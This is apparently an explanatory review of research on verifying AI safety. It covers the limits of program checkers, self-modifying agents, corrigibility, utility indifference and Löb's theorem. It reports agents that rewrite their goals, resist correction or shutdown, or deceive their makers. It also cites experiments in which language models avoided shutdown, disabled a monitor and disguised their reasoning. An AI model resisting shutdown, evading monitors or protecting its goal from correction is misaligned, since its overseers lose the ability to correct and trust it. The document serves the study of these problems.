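*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) starts with an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that examines each one before it runs. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, can read all the code and can take as long as it needs. But it must back its verdicts with certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For instance, to certify that a program opens a safe, the gatekeeper can give the number of steps after which the safe opens. Anyone can then check this by running the program for that many steps.

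Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately. The program must never open the safe, must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and must eventually answer every customer.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes. Run the program until the safe opens. | No. The next step might open it. |
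| Never leak the secret | No. Nobody can always tell a report that has ended from one that is merely slow. | No. Two reports that match so far may differ later. |
| Always answer | No. A customer who is still waiting may be about to get an answer. | No. There is always another customer. |

The proof behind each "no" resembles the one about HaltHarm. The proof for the leak uses a program that publishes a zero if it receives the first memo. If it receives the second, it runs a long computation and publishes a zero only when that finishes. If the computation never halts, the second report stays blank, so a reader who could see the complete reports would know which memo the program had received. The gatekeeper could confirm this leak only by confirming that the computation never halts.

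Checking compliance with the duty to answer fails in a similar way. Each time a customer arrives, a program runs the same computation from the start, for *n* steps for customer number *n*. The program answers if the computation is still running and stays silent forever if the computation has finished. If the computation halts at step 1,000, the program serves the first 999 customers and none after that. If the computation never halts, every customer gets an answer. However many customers the gatekeeper sees served, it can't be sure the program will answer the next one.

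A "no" in the table means only that any checker will fail on some cases. Many leaks are easy to confirm. For example, if one report begins with "yes" and the other with "no", comparing them proves there is a leak.

Pérez-Acle also proves that evidence can confirm every program in a category only if, for each one, some finite record of its visible behaviour conclusively shows that it belongs there. Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others must classify the program that never does anything visible as either compliant or in violation. Either way, evidence can't confirm every program in that category, because a program that has been silent for a year might still act tomorrow.

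He therefore advises rule writers to require something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit function before it changes any file. Evidence can confirm that the program took the required action but not that the change was harmless, so the advice helps most when the action itself makes harm less likely.

His worked example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, the gatekeeper could eventually show that the program is unsafe by pointing to the exception. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but only a proof could show it. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. To check that his test could detect an unsafe program,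 he ran it on a similar one that opens the safe on finding a square of at least a million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. For any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that the rules miss. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Finding a certificate would therefore make that certificate false. Since the rules never certify an unsafe program, the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The missed program is only slightly longer than the code that checks certificates, so a gatekeeper who adds rules to cover it will miss another program about as long as the new set of rules.

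### What a time limit changes

Most real programs run under some kind of time limit. If a program may take at most a million steps, a gatekeeper can find out whether it would open the safe within that limit by running it for a million steps in a sandbox, an environment where it can't affect anything outside. The same test shows whether the program follows the other two rules, as long as the number of customers is also limited.

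Pérez-Acle proves that the gatekeeper cannot save time by reading the code instead and still be right about every program. Suppose a checker always finishes in half the time limit. Someone could write a program that runs this checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The program still has half the time left after the verdict, so it can always make the verdict wrong. A checker that is never wrong must therefore spend roughly the whole time limit on at least one program. The exact fraction depends on how efficiently one program can run another.

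He tried this with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, building a new program against each checker at each limit. The checker that ran programs for the whole limit was always right, while the seven faster ones were always wrong. Those seven included one that ran programs for half the limit, one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin.

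The theorem also weakens the objection that real computers have limited memory. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2*ᵐ* possible states, so a checker that waits that many steps will see everything the program can do. This makes a perfect checker possible in principle, but hopelessly slow in the worst case. For a program with only 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, the checker might have to wait 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

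With an ordinary time limit, the computing time needed is much more manageable. A program that may run for an hour needs about an hour's trial, which roughly doubles the total computing time. More seriously, a trial covers only the input used in it, and Pérez-Acle's safety rule concerns a single run on one fixed input. An assistant that reads its owner's email could receive more different messages than anyone could test.

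### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper doesn't need the right verdict on every program. Suppose that a company needs its assistant to run a few dozen kinds of accounting script. The gatekeeper then needs a test that admits all of those scripts and never admits a program that breaks the rules. It doesn't matter if the test also turns away harmless programs that nobody needs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations exactly when such a test exists, and he gives several examples already in use:

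- The Linux operating system has a verifier for small programs that extend its core. It admits only those it can prove safe.
- Ethereum, a network that runs programs on shared computers, sets a limit on how much computation each transaction may use.
- A runtime monitor lets a program start and blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.
- Proof-carrying code arrives with a proof of its own safety, which the gatekeeper checks.

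These methods would treat the Goldbach program differently. A verifier like the one in Linux would reject it. A monitor would let it search forever, but would stop it from opening the safe if it ever found a counterexample. A gatekeeper that required a proof could not approve it until mathematicians proved the conjecture.

Even then, someone would have to check that they had proved the right thing. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It replaced an equation with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 then passed as a pair that adds up to any even number from 6 upwards. All six proof-checking programs correctly accepted the result, because the statement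 as written was true, even though it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture. A safety proof has the same weakness if the rule it proves doesn't quite match what the makers meant.

Rejecting doubtful programs also means rejecting some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how many on every possible model of a certain simple kind, using a test that admitted only models without the forbidden operation. The test admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, an equally crude test admitted 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. Better tests would admit more, and makers who write their programs with the test in mind would have even fewer safe ones rejected. But the forbidden operation in these models is a single named instruction, which Pérez-Acle says is not a model of harm.

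### How often the hard cases turn up

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% opened the safe. Longer programs needed longer tests, though not much longer. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length but 30.2% at the longest. Running them for 32 steps cut the share missed at the longest length to 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length.

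Even with extra time, tests of the rule about secrets still rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. These programs published the same endless report at two different speeds, so one copy was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it seldom arises by chance but that someone who writes a program to defeat a particular checker can produce it every time. His figures may make the tests look somewhat better than they are, since he left out programs whose behaviour his methods couldn't settle, and those are probably the most likely to fool a test. He also warns that results from random programs can't be used to estimate how often deployed AI systems would cause the problem. Short tests might work well on code from an assistant that merely makes mistakes, but an assistant whose aims conflict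 with the rules would have a reason to look for the rare program that gets past the tests. How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends heavily on whether the system has such aims.

Alfonseca and colleagues were willing to accept a small error rate, but no checker can keep its chance of error small on every program. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that uses random choices and has at least a two-thirds chance of being right about every program could be turned into one that is always right, which is impossible. A checker that is wrong about one program in a million on average may be wrong about that program every time, and an adversary needs only one such program to get past it.

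### Supervisors that need supervisors

Makers might use a second advanced AI to check the first, expecting it to catch things a fixed checker misses. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this would not solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks can monitor only part of what that system does, and the system might change for the worse in the part that isn't monitored. A supervisor strong enough to follow everything must be able to run any program, which in his terms makes it a general AI too. It would then need its own supervisor, which would need another, so the last supervisor in the chain would always be unchecked.

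The first half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument is a fair warning about testing. It describes a system whose first version behaves correctly on one input, its second on two, and so on, with each version misbehaving on all other inputs. If the makers add only one test per version, every version passes all its tests despite being unsafe.

But the weak supervisor in his argument judges only by watching how the system responds to a limited set of inputs. If a program has no instruction that could open the safe, a supervisor that reads the code can establish that it is safe for every input. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the system it checks if that system has to supply a proof of safety, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that makers can demand proofs, but he points out that the system then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too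 complex.

His theorem about the tower also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. He explains why a supervisor might need to be able to run any program, but not why it would need to rewrite its own code. Its makers could freeze that code, and by his own account, lasting certification is possible for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A frozen supervisor might fall behind a system that kept improving. Its makers would then have to replace it, but they could examine the replacement before putting it in charge.

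He also calls the reliability of each particular supervisor undecidable, which is a loose use of the term. A problem is undecidable when it covers infinitely many questions and no single program can answer all of them correctly. Whether one particular supervisor is reliable is a single question with a definite answer, which may be easy or hard to find. CSER's point about particular programs therefore also applies to supervisors. The tower argument does show that people can't get a guarantee just by adding more AI systems. At some point they need a supervisor that they can verify by other means.

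### What changes when the program can rewrite itself

Self-modification makes undecidability no worse, because a program that rewrites itself is equivalent to an ordinary program that edits a file. The file holds the instructions, and a fixed program, called an interpreter, reads them and carries them out. Some of the instructions make the interpreter overwrite others, but the interpreter itself never changes. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar conclusion, since his theorem on whether safety survives a rewrite is Rice's theorem applied to the effect of the rewrite.

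Self-modification does change how much a check of the code covers. The harmless Goldbach search prints an exception and stops, and a reader can clear it because no instruction opens the safe. If the program can rewrite itself, this check covers its behaviour only until the first rewrite, which might add such an instruction. To clear the program for good, the checker must also show that no rewrite the program could make would add one.

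Makers can sometimes prove that every later version of a self-modifying program is safe by limiting the rewrites. For example, they might let the search program change only the order in which it tests numbers. If they prove that the first version is safe and that every permitted rewrite turns a safe version into another safe version, then all later versions are safe, however many there are. This is much easier than examining an endless series of programs one by one, but the limits may rule out most of the improvements that made self-modification attractive.

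Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 version makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can decide whether a system will be safe after its next change, even if people know that it is safe today. His theorem doesn't establish this, because it also covers programs that are unsafe to begin with. In his example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite removes every answer except one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe today also knows that it will be unsafe after the rewrite. The claim holds for some other rewrites, such as one that leaves a program safe only if some unrelated computation halts.

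Developers can examine each new version before it runs instead of limiting rewrites in advance. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that accept or reject proposed updates. They prove that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else. Their proof uses an update that would work well if the gate rejected it and badly if the gate accepted it. They acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also show that the problem remains when the gate only has to find one good update in a list instead of judging them all.

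A gate that may make some mistakes has more room. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an unlimited series of updates. The chances of accepting a harmful update at each step must add up to a finite total, and the chances of accepting a good one must add up without limit, so that improvement never dries up. As with the yearly risk of losing control, a small but constant error rate isn't good enough, and the rate has to fall quickly enough as the updates go on. The paper proves that this is possible in some settings and impossible in others. (Some researchers have proposed systems that rewrite themselves only after proving the change worthwhile, which has difficulties of its own.)

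Moser and colleagues find that a time limit helps here too. A gate that scores a limited number of candidates over a fixed number of steps can always find one with a better score, if one exists. But the score covers only those steps, and they construct a series of updates in which each version scores higher than the last but is actually worse. Similarly, if a bookkeeping agent's makers test it on a week of receipts, each update might handle the week a little better but make more mistakes in the annual accounts. Testing each update on a full year of receipts would catch this, but it would take about fifty times as long.

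## A chess-playing agent that can rewrite its own goal

Gates that test updates matter less if a system would reject harmful updates on its own. Omohundro expected most systems to at least reject changes to their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized his claim in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they analyzed.

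In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program. After each move, the program returns the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's utility function is the latest reward, and its designers expect it to look for good moves. But a bug in the program lets the agent replace its utility function, and it could choose one that always returns 1, the maximum, even for a lost position.

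### An action that also picks the next agent

In the standard mathematical model of an agent, the agent acts and then observes something at each time step. Its policy determines each action based on everything that has happened so far, and its utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. A discount factor, γ, makes later scores count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point one step from now counts as 0.9, and a point two steps from now as 0.81. The agent's actions cannot change its policy or its utility function.

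Everitt and colleagues removed that protection by giving every action two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world. The other selects the policy the agent uses at the next step or, in a second version of the model, its next utility function. To stay the same, the agent selects the policy or utility function it already has. It can make any change at any step, which is more freedom than a real system would have. If it still avoids harmful changes, a more limited agent has fewer chances to make them.

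The utility function in this model scores only what happens in the world, so the designers can't use it to penalise self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that a penalty would be hard to write anyway, because some changes are useful, such as those that let the agent pick nearly the same moves faster. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, since a policy already includes how the agent responds to experience.

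### Three ways to value the rewrite

The agent compares actions by the total score it expects from each:

value = expected total of *s*₀ + γ*s*₁ + γ²*s*₂ + …

Here *s*ₖ is the score *k* steps from now. To fill in these scores, the agent needs a utility function and a prediction of how it will behave. It could use the utility function it has now, *u*, or the one it will have by then, *u*ₖ. It could predict the history *h* that follows if its present policy keeps choosing, or the history *h*′ that follows if its changed self takes over. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by these choices:

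- A hedonistic agent uses *s*ₖ = *u*ₖ(*h*). It scores each step with whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent uses *s*ₖ = *u*(*h*). It keeps its present utility function and overlooks the effect of a change on its own behaviour.
- A realistic agent uses *s*ₖ = *u*(*h*′). It keeps its present utility function and foresees that its changed self will act differently.

To illustrate the difference, suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play averages 0.6 per step. After the rewrite, the agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so it would earn only, say, 0.1 per step by the original function. The discounted total of a steady score is ten times the score per step, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Honest play is therefore worth 6, counting from the first step after the choice.

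| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Does it foresee acting differently? | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | No, but foresight would make no difference | 6 | 10 | Makes the rewrite |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

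### Why the results hold for any such agent

Theorem 14 in the paper shows that a hedonistic agent can do no better than install a function that always returns 1. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 10, and the rewrite guarantees 10 whatever moves follow. Foresight doesn't prevent the rewrite, because the new function also scores bad chess moves as 1.

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent. The agent assumes that its present policy will choose every future move, and it scores the result with its present utility function, so the modification doesn't affect the value it calculates. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid the rewrite, and it may damage itself by accident.

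Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy for its utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions as judged by that original function. Suppose the agent is considering a policy that would play worse after some possible reply from its opponent. It could make the same chess move and keep its original policy, which would be worth more. Since it always takes the most valuable action, it rejects the worse policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

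Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one best policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, which could equally follow a different best policy and wreck themselves. Theorem 16 rules out such self-damage for realistic agents because it covers every best policy, however the agent breaks ties. They can still make harmless changes. The theorem also applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, so a later version might contain terrible responses to positions that never come up.

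The realistic agent could still cheat by tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Theorem 16 protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it.

Designers can build the other two agents without meaning to. Those who think of an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant one. Designing a system to maximise its score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, can produce a hedonistic one. Everitt and colleagues consider building a hedonistic agent the more dangerous mistake. After rewriting its goal, such an agent might care only about staying switched on to keep getting perfect scores, though it might equally not care whether anyone shut it down.

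### The same agent refuses correction

Suppose the chess agent's makers notice that it easily beats beginners and want to change its goal to teaching them. An agent with the new goal would win less often and earn 0.3 a step as measured by the old goal. The realistic agent therefore values the correction at 3 and playing on unchanged at 6. It rejects the correction for the same reason it rejected the rewrite, and it would give up anything worth less than 3 to stop its makers from making the correction.

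Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist if its makers try to change a badly specified goal. Theorem 16 doesn't prove this, because the model includes no makers who can step in. The resistance follows from how the agent values the future, if it can foresee the correction and do something about it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the reasoning to human overrides in general. Such an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goal as part of its environment, and it can try to influence them like any other part.

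A system that learns its goal gradually from people can have a similar problem. If a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns, the agent has reason to modify itself to stop learning, which locks in whatever it has understood so far.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro's argument needs the stronger claim that rational agents in general will do so. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires it. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. They argue that she never fails to pursue a goal she has, because she hadn't yet turned down any cake when she dropped the goal, and she no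 longer had the goal when she declined the slice.

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that the agent makes its mistake when it decides to drop its goal. A person who drops the goal of painting a wall blue, knowing she will then never finish, gives up a necessary means to something she still wants. Another participant compared the paper's argument with Theorem 14. Southan answered that the argument shows only that it wouldn't be irrational for AI systems to change their goals, not that they will, and that it isn't about hedonistic agents.

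The critic's reply seems right for an agent that wants the wall to be blue, rather than one that only wants to succeed at whatever it is trying to do. But people could build either kind, and rationality alone doesn't determine which they get. The case for expecting agents to preserve their goals therefore has to be based on how developers build and train them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts more of the framework but questions whether an agent that keeps its goal will therefore resist shutdown. An agent may have several goals, and one could be to respect people's wishes. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. In the chess example, suppose the agent's own utility function also deducts 4 points for defying its makers. Playing on against their wishes is then worth 2 and accepting the correction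 is worth 3, so the agent accepts. By the logic of Theorem 16, it would also preserve this respect through later changes to itself. Goal preservation is therefore an advantage if makers get this part of the goal right the first time.

Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about avoiding catastrophe should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on might cause one. This argument works only if the agent already cares about roughly the right things. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample in which a system is uncertain about its goal but knows that it has to do with people's internal satisfaction. The system would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

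Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. He also notes that the task involved no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about what a system would do when the stakes are high.

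Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this trade-off more closely. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model well behind the leading ones of late 2026, a series of choices between losing an assigned goal and doing some harm to keep it. They separately measured how important the model rated each goal and how severe it rated each harm. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and less likely when the harm was more severe. Adding these two effects together explained over half of the variation in choices held back for testing. This resembles the agent with a 4-point penalty for defiance, since the model tends to protect its goal but will give it up if keeping it would do enough harm.

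The same study warns against taking comfort from low rates of harm. The model did harm less often when it had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox. But in most of the runs without harm, it never reached a decision, so these runs provide little evidence about whether it would have refused.

There is less evidence about models that rewrite themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 self-improvement experiments on six models, in which a shared core of values persisted and no model adopted values favouring deception or harm. But the experiments measured only stated values. GPT-4o kept the shared vocabulary through more than 100 rounds of changes, but in a blind comparison a judge couldn't tell the changed versions from the earlier ones. A system could keep describing its goal in the same words while its behaviour drifted or, as in this case, while little changed.

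### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues wanted agents with no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves these traits in any system it creates or becomes. Penalties for bad behaviour wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover, much as Yudkowsky's system searched for unblocked plans.

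They studied the simplest kind of correction, an off switch, and set five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

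The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose playing on is worth 6 to the chess agent and its makers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. If the designers set the value of shutting down at 2, the agent expects 4 on average. If it could keep everyone away from the button with a lie that reduces its payoff by 0.5, it would get 5.5, so it lies. If they set the value at 10 instead, the agent gains by being switched off, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to alarm its makers into pressing the button. The agent gains nothing from either preventing or causing a shutdown only if the value is 6.

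But the value of playing on changes all the time, for instance whenever the agent reaches a winning position. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method based on work by Armstrong, called utility indifference, which keeps the two sides equal. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus this compensation:

compensation = value it expects if nobody presses − shutdown score it expects if somebody does

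The total always equals the value of carrying on, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a shutdown. It also shuts down properly when it is supposed to. But the method fails the fourth requirement, which matters most for a system that can modify itself.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software that will run all the heavy machinery. The agent can choose whether to make the machines obey the shutdown button. Suppose it expects a score of 6 from the project if it includes this feature and 6.1 if it saves time by leaving it out. Machines that kept running after a shutdown would be a disaster, so the designers score that outcome −100, against 0 for a safe stop. The compensation for leaving out the feature is then 6.1 + 100 = 106.1, which cancels the penalty and brings the total after a shutdown back to 6.1. The agent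 therefore leaves the feature out, and it would do the same if the penalty were a million.

The same calculation applies when the agent rewrites its own code. It would let its makers switch it off today, but it wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that they could switch off its next version. A realistic agent preserves only what its present utility function rewards, and utility indifference cancels out any reward for a successor that shuts down when the button is pressed. The makers could therefore lose control at the first upgrade, even if the agent never resists them.

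Utility indifference also gives the agent a strange reason to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It then builds a device that presses the button on tails. The button now stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 in that case, and the compensation raises the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. The agent's expected value has doubled, although the coin's odds are unchanged. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this fault, but they considered the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour harder to repair. They concluded that nobody had yet met all five requirements.

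### Proposals from 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of values and claims to meet all five requirements, even for agents that see only part of their environment and make copies of themselves. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead converts nearly any existing goal into a corrigible version.

Hudson gives the example of an agent that must cross a tile to reach its target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables these requests. Suppose that going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10 to the agent, taking the detour is worth 9, and going straight while accepting requests is worth 6. Without intervention, the agent goes straight and refuses. If the designers ban refusal, it takes the detour. If they reward it enough for accepting, it waits on the tile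 for a request.

Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it never needs the detour. The method then scores each route as if the agent would refuse, even if it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and lets its makers stop it on the way.

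The agent receives this score when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect. Rewriting its utility function would come too late to raise the score, so the hedonistic agent no longer has a reason to do it. Hudson assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions, and proves that the transformed goal then doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update.

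For successors, Hudson adds a penalty for any action that creates an agent without the same property, and lets the agent refuse updates to its successors as well as to itself. The penalty requires a known set of such actions. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests, for the short term, covering actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. Hudson had rejected penalties for each way of blocking a shutdown because designers would miss some, and this list has the same problem. Soares and colleagues got stuck at the same point.

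In an experiment with three language models, Hudson set coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models also learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. Instructions to pursue the transformed goal cut this to 1%. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, because corrigibility only makes a bad goal easier to correct. The instructions were just a prompt, and Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust. This experiment and two others in simple simulated worlds tested whether agents accept correction. They did not test the claim about successors, which still rests on the theory.

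Some other methods reduce performance more. Thorstad examines one that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so that they have nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown. In a simple game that normally lasts two steps, an agent can press a button to get three more steps and collect more coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad doubts that this loss of performance is justified until researchers know how much agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

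### Small errors that grow

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but gives each realistic agent one of four flaws. It calculates the most value each agent could lose from any later step onward. The table uses the paper's formulas with a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent could lose at most 10.

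| Flaw | Invented size of the flaw | Most the agent can lose, looking ahead from step *t* | Does the limit grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best | 0.01 in total value | 0.01 ÷ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, up to 10 | Yes, exponentially |
| Its utility function is slightly wrong | 0.01 a step | 0.2 | No |
| Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong | Probabilities off by 0.01 | About 1.7 | No |
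| It discounts the future too heavily | Varies | Depends on the size of the error | No |

Self-modification worsens an agent's choices only if they are already imperfect. Discounting gives distant losses little weight, so a loss of one point at step 45 counts for less than 0.01 at step 1. An agent whose choices can fall short of the best by 0.01 might therefore adopt a policy that will lose a full point from step 45 onwards. By step 67 it could lose everything. According to Tětek and colleagues, an agent with the same flaw that can't modify itself stays within 0.01 of the best at every step.

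The other three flaws don't grow, because those agents still optimise perfectly. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs rejects any change that looks worse by those beliefs, so its later versions are no more mistaken than the first. If the shortfall in the first row is zero, the loss is zero at every step, which gives Theorem 16 again with a much shorter proof.

Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to decline this badly. They calculated the worst case for an agent that can change anything about itself and has no makers to correct it. Less discounting also slows the decline. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same proportional error, the agent wouldn't lose everything until about step 689, even in the worst case. Someone who really cared 10% less about each step than the one before could ignore the problem. But designers often use discounting because planning far ahead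 takes too much computing power, while the people affected care about the later years as much as the early ones. Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to work on corrigibility, since makers who can correct the agent at step 20 can prevent what would otherwise happen at step 67.

With a wrong utility function, the loss stays at 0.2 only because the initial error was small, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. If the makers got the goal badly wrong, the agent could lose most of the available value from the start, and a realistic agent would then protect that goal from change.

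Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each change will do to it, and they name this as the next assumption to relax. Suppose the chess agent finds new code that should raise its earnings from 0.6 to 0.62 a step, but estimates a 1% chance that the code will break something and leave it with 0.1. It values the change at 0.99 × 6.2 + 0.01 × 1, or about 6.15, and accepts. If the true chance of a fault is 10%, the change is worth only about 5.7, less than the 6 it already had. The agent has the right goal and judges the future by it, yet makes itself worse. Such mistakes become harder to avoid when the new version plays better than the old one, because the old version can't predict its successor's moves.

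## Can a system trust the successor it builds?

A system that can't predict its successor's actions might still prove something general about them. For example, a chess program could prove that a stronger program never makes an illegal move without knowing which moves it will choose. Researchers have tried to use such proofs to make self-modification safe, but they ran into a limit of mathematical logic.

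### A machine that needs proof before it changes

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, and another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, statements the machine takes as given, about its hardware, starting code, environment and utility function. It produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

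The value of leaving the code alone includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the present code would earn 600 over the rest of the machine's life, an available rewrite would earn 620, and another day's search would turn up a rewrite that earns 650. Waiting is then worth about 650, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better, and it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite the machine accepts globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and utility function.

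The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry anyone, since people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either, but people often adopt changes on good evidence without proof. A proof also covers only what the axioms describe. If the utility function omits something the makers care about, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

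When a rewrite only speeds up one calculation, the machine can examine the new code directly. A version that will go on to rewrite itself is harder to approve, because it will act on proofs the old version has never examined.

### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this harder case. Its agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. In simplified form, each agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe.

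Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same theory T, meaning the same axioms and methods of proof. The agent can see from the successor's code that it will act only when T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent must conclude that the action really will be safe, which it can do only if it believes that whatever T proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out this belief. If a theory can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. In symbols, ⊢ means "proves" and □P means "T can prove P":

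if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

This holds for any theory T with enough arithmetic to prove facts about its own proofs. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T can prove L, then P is true." Logicians know how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. If T could prove L, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. By what L states, T could then prove P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
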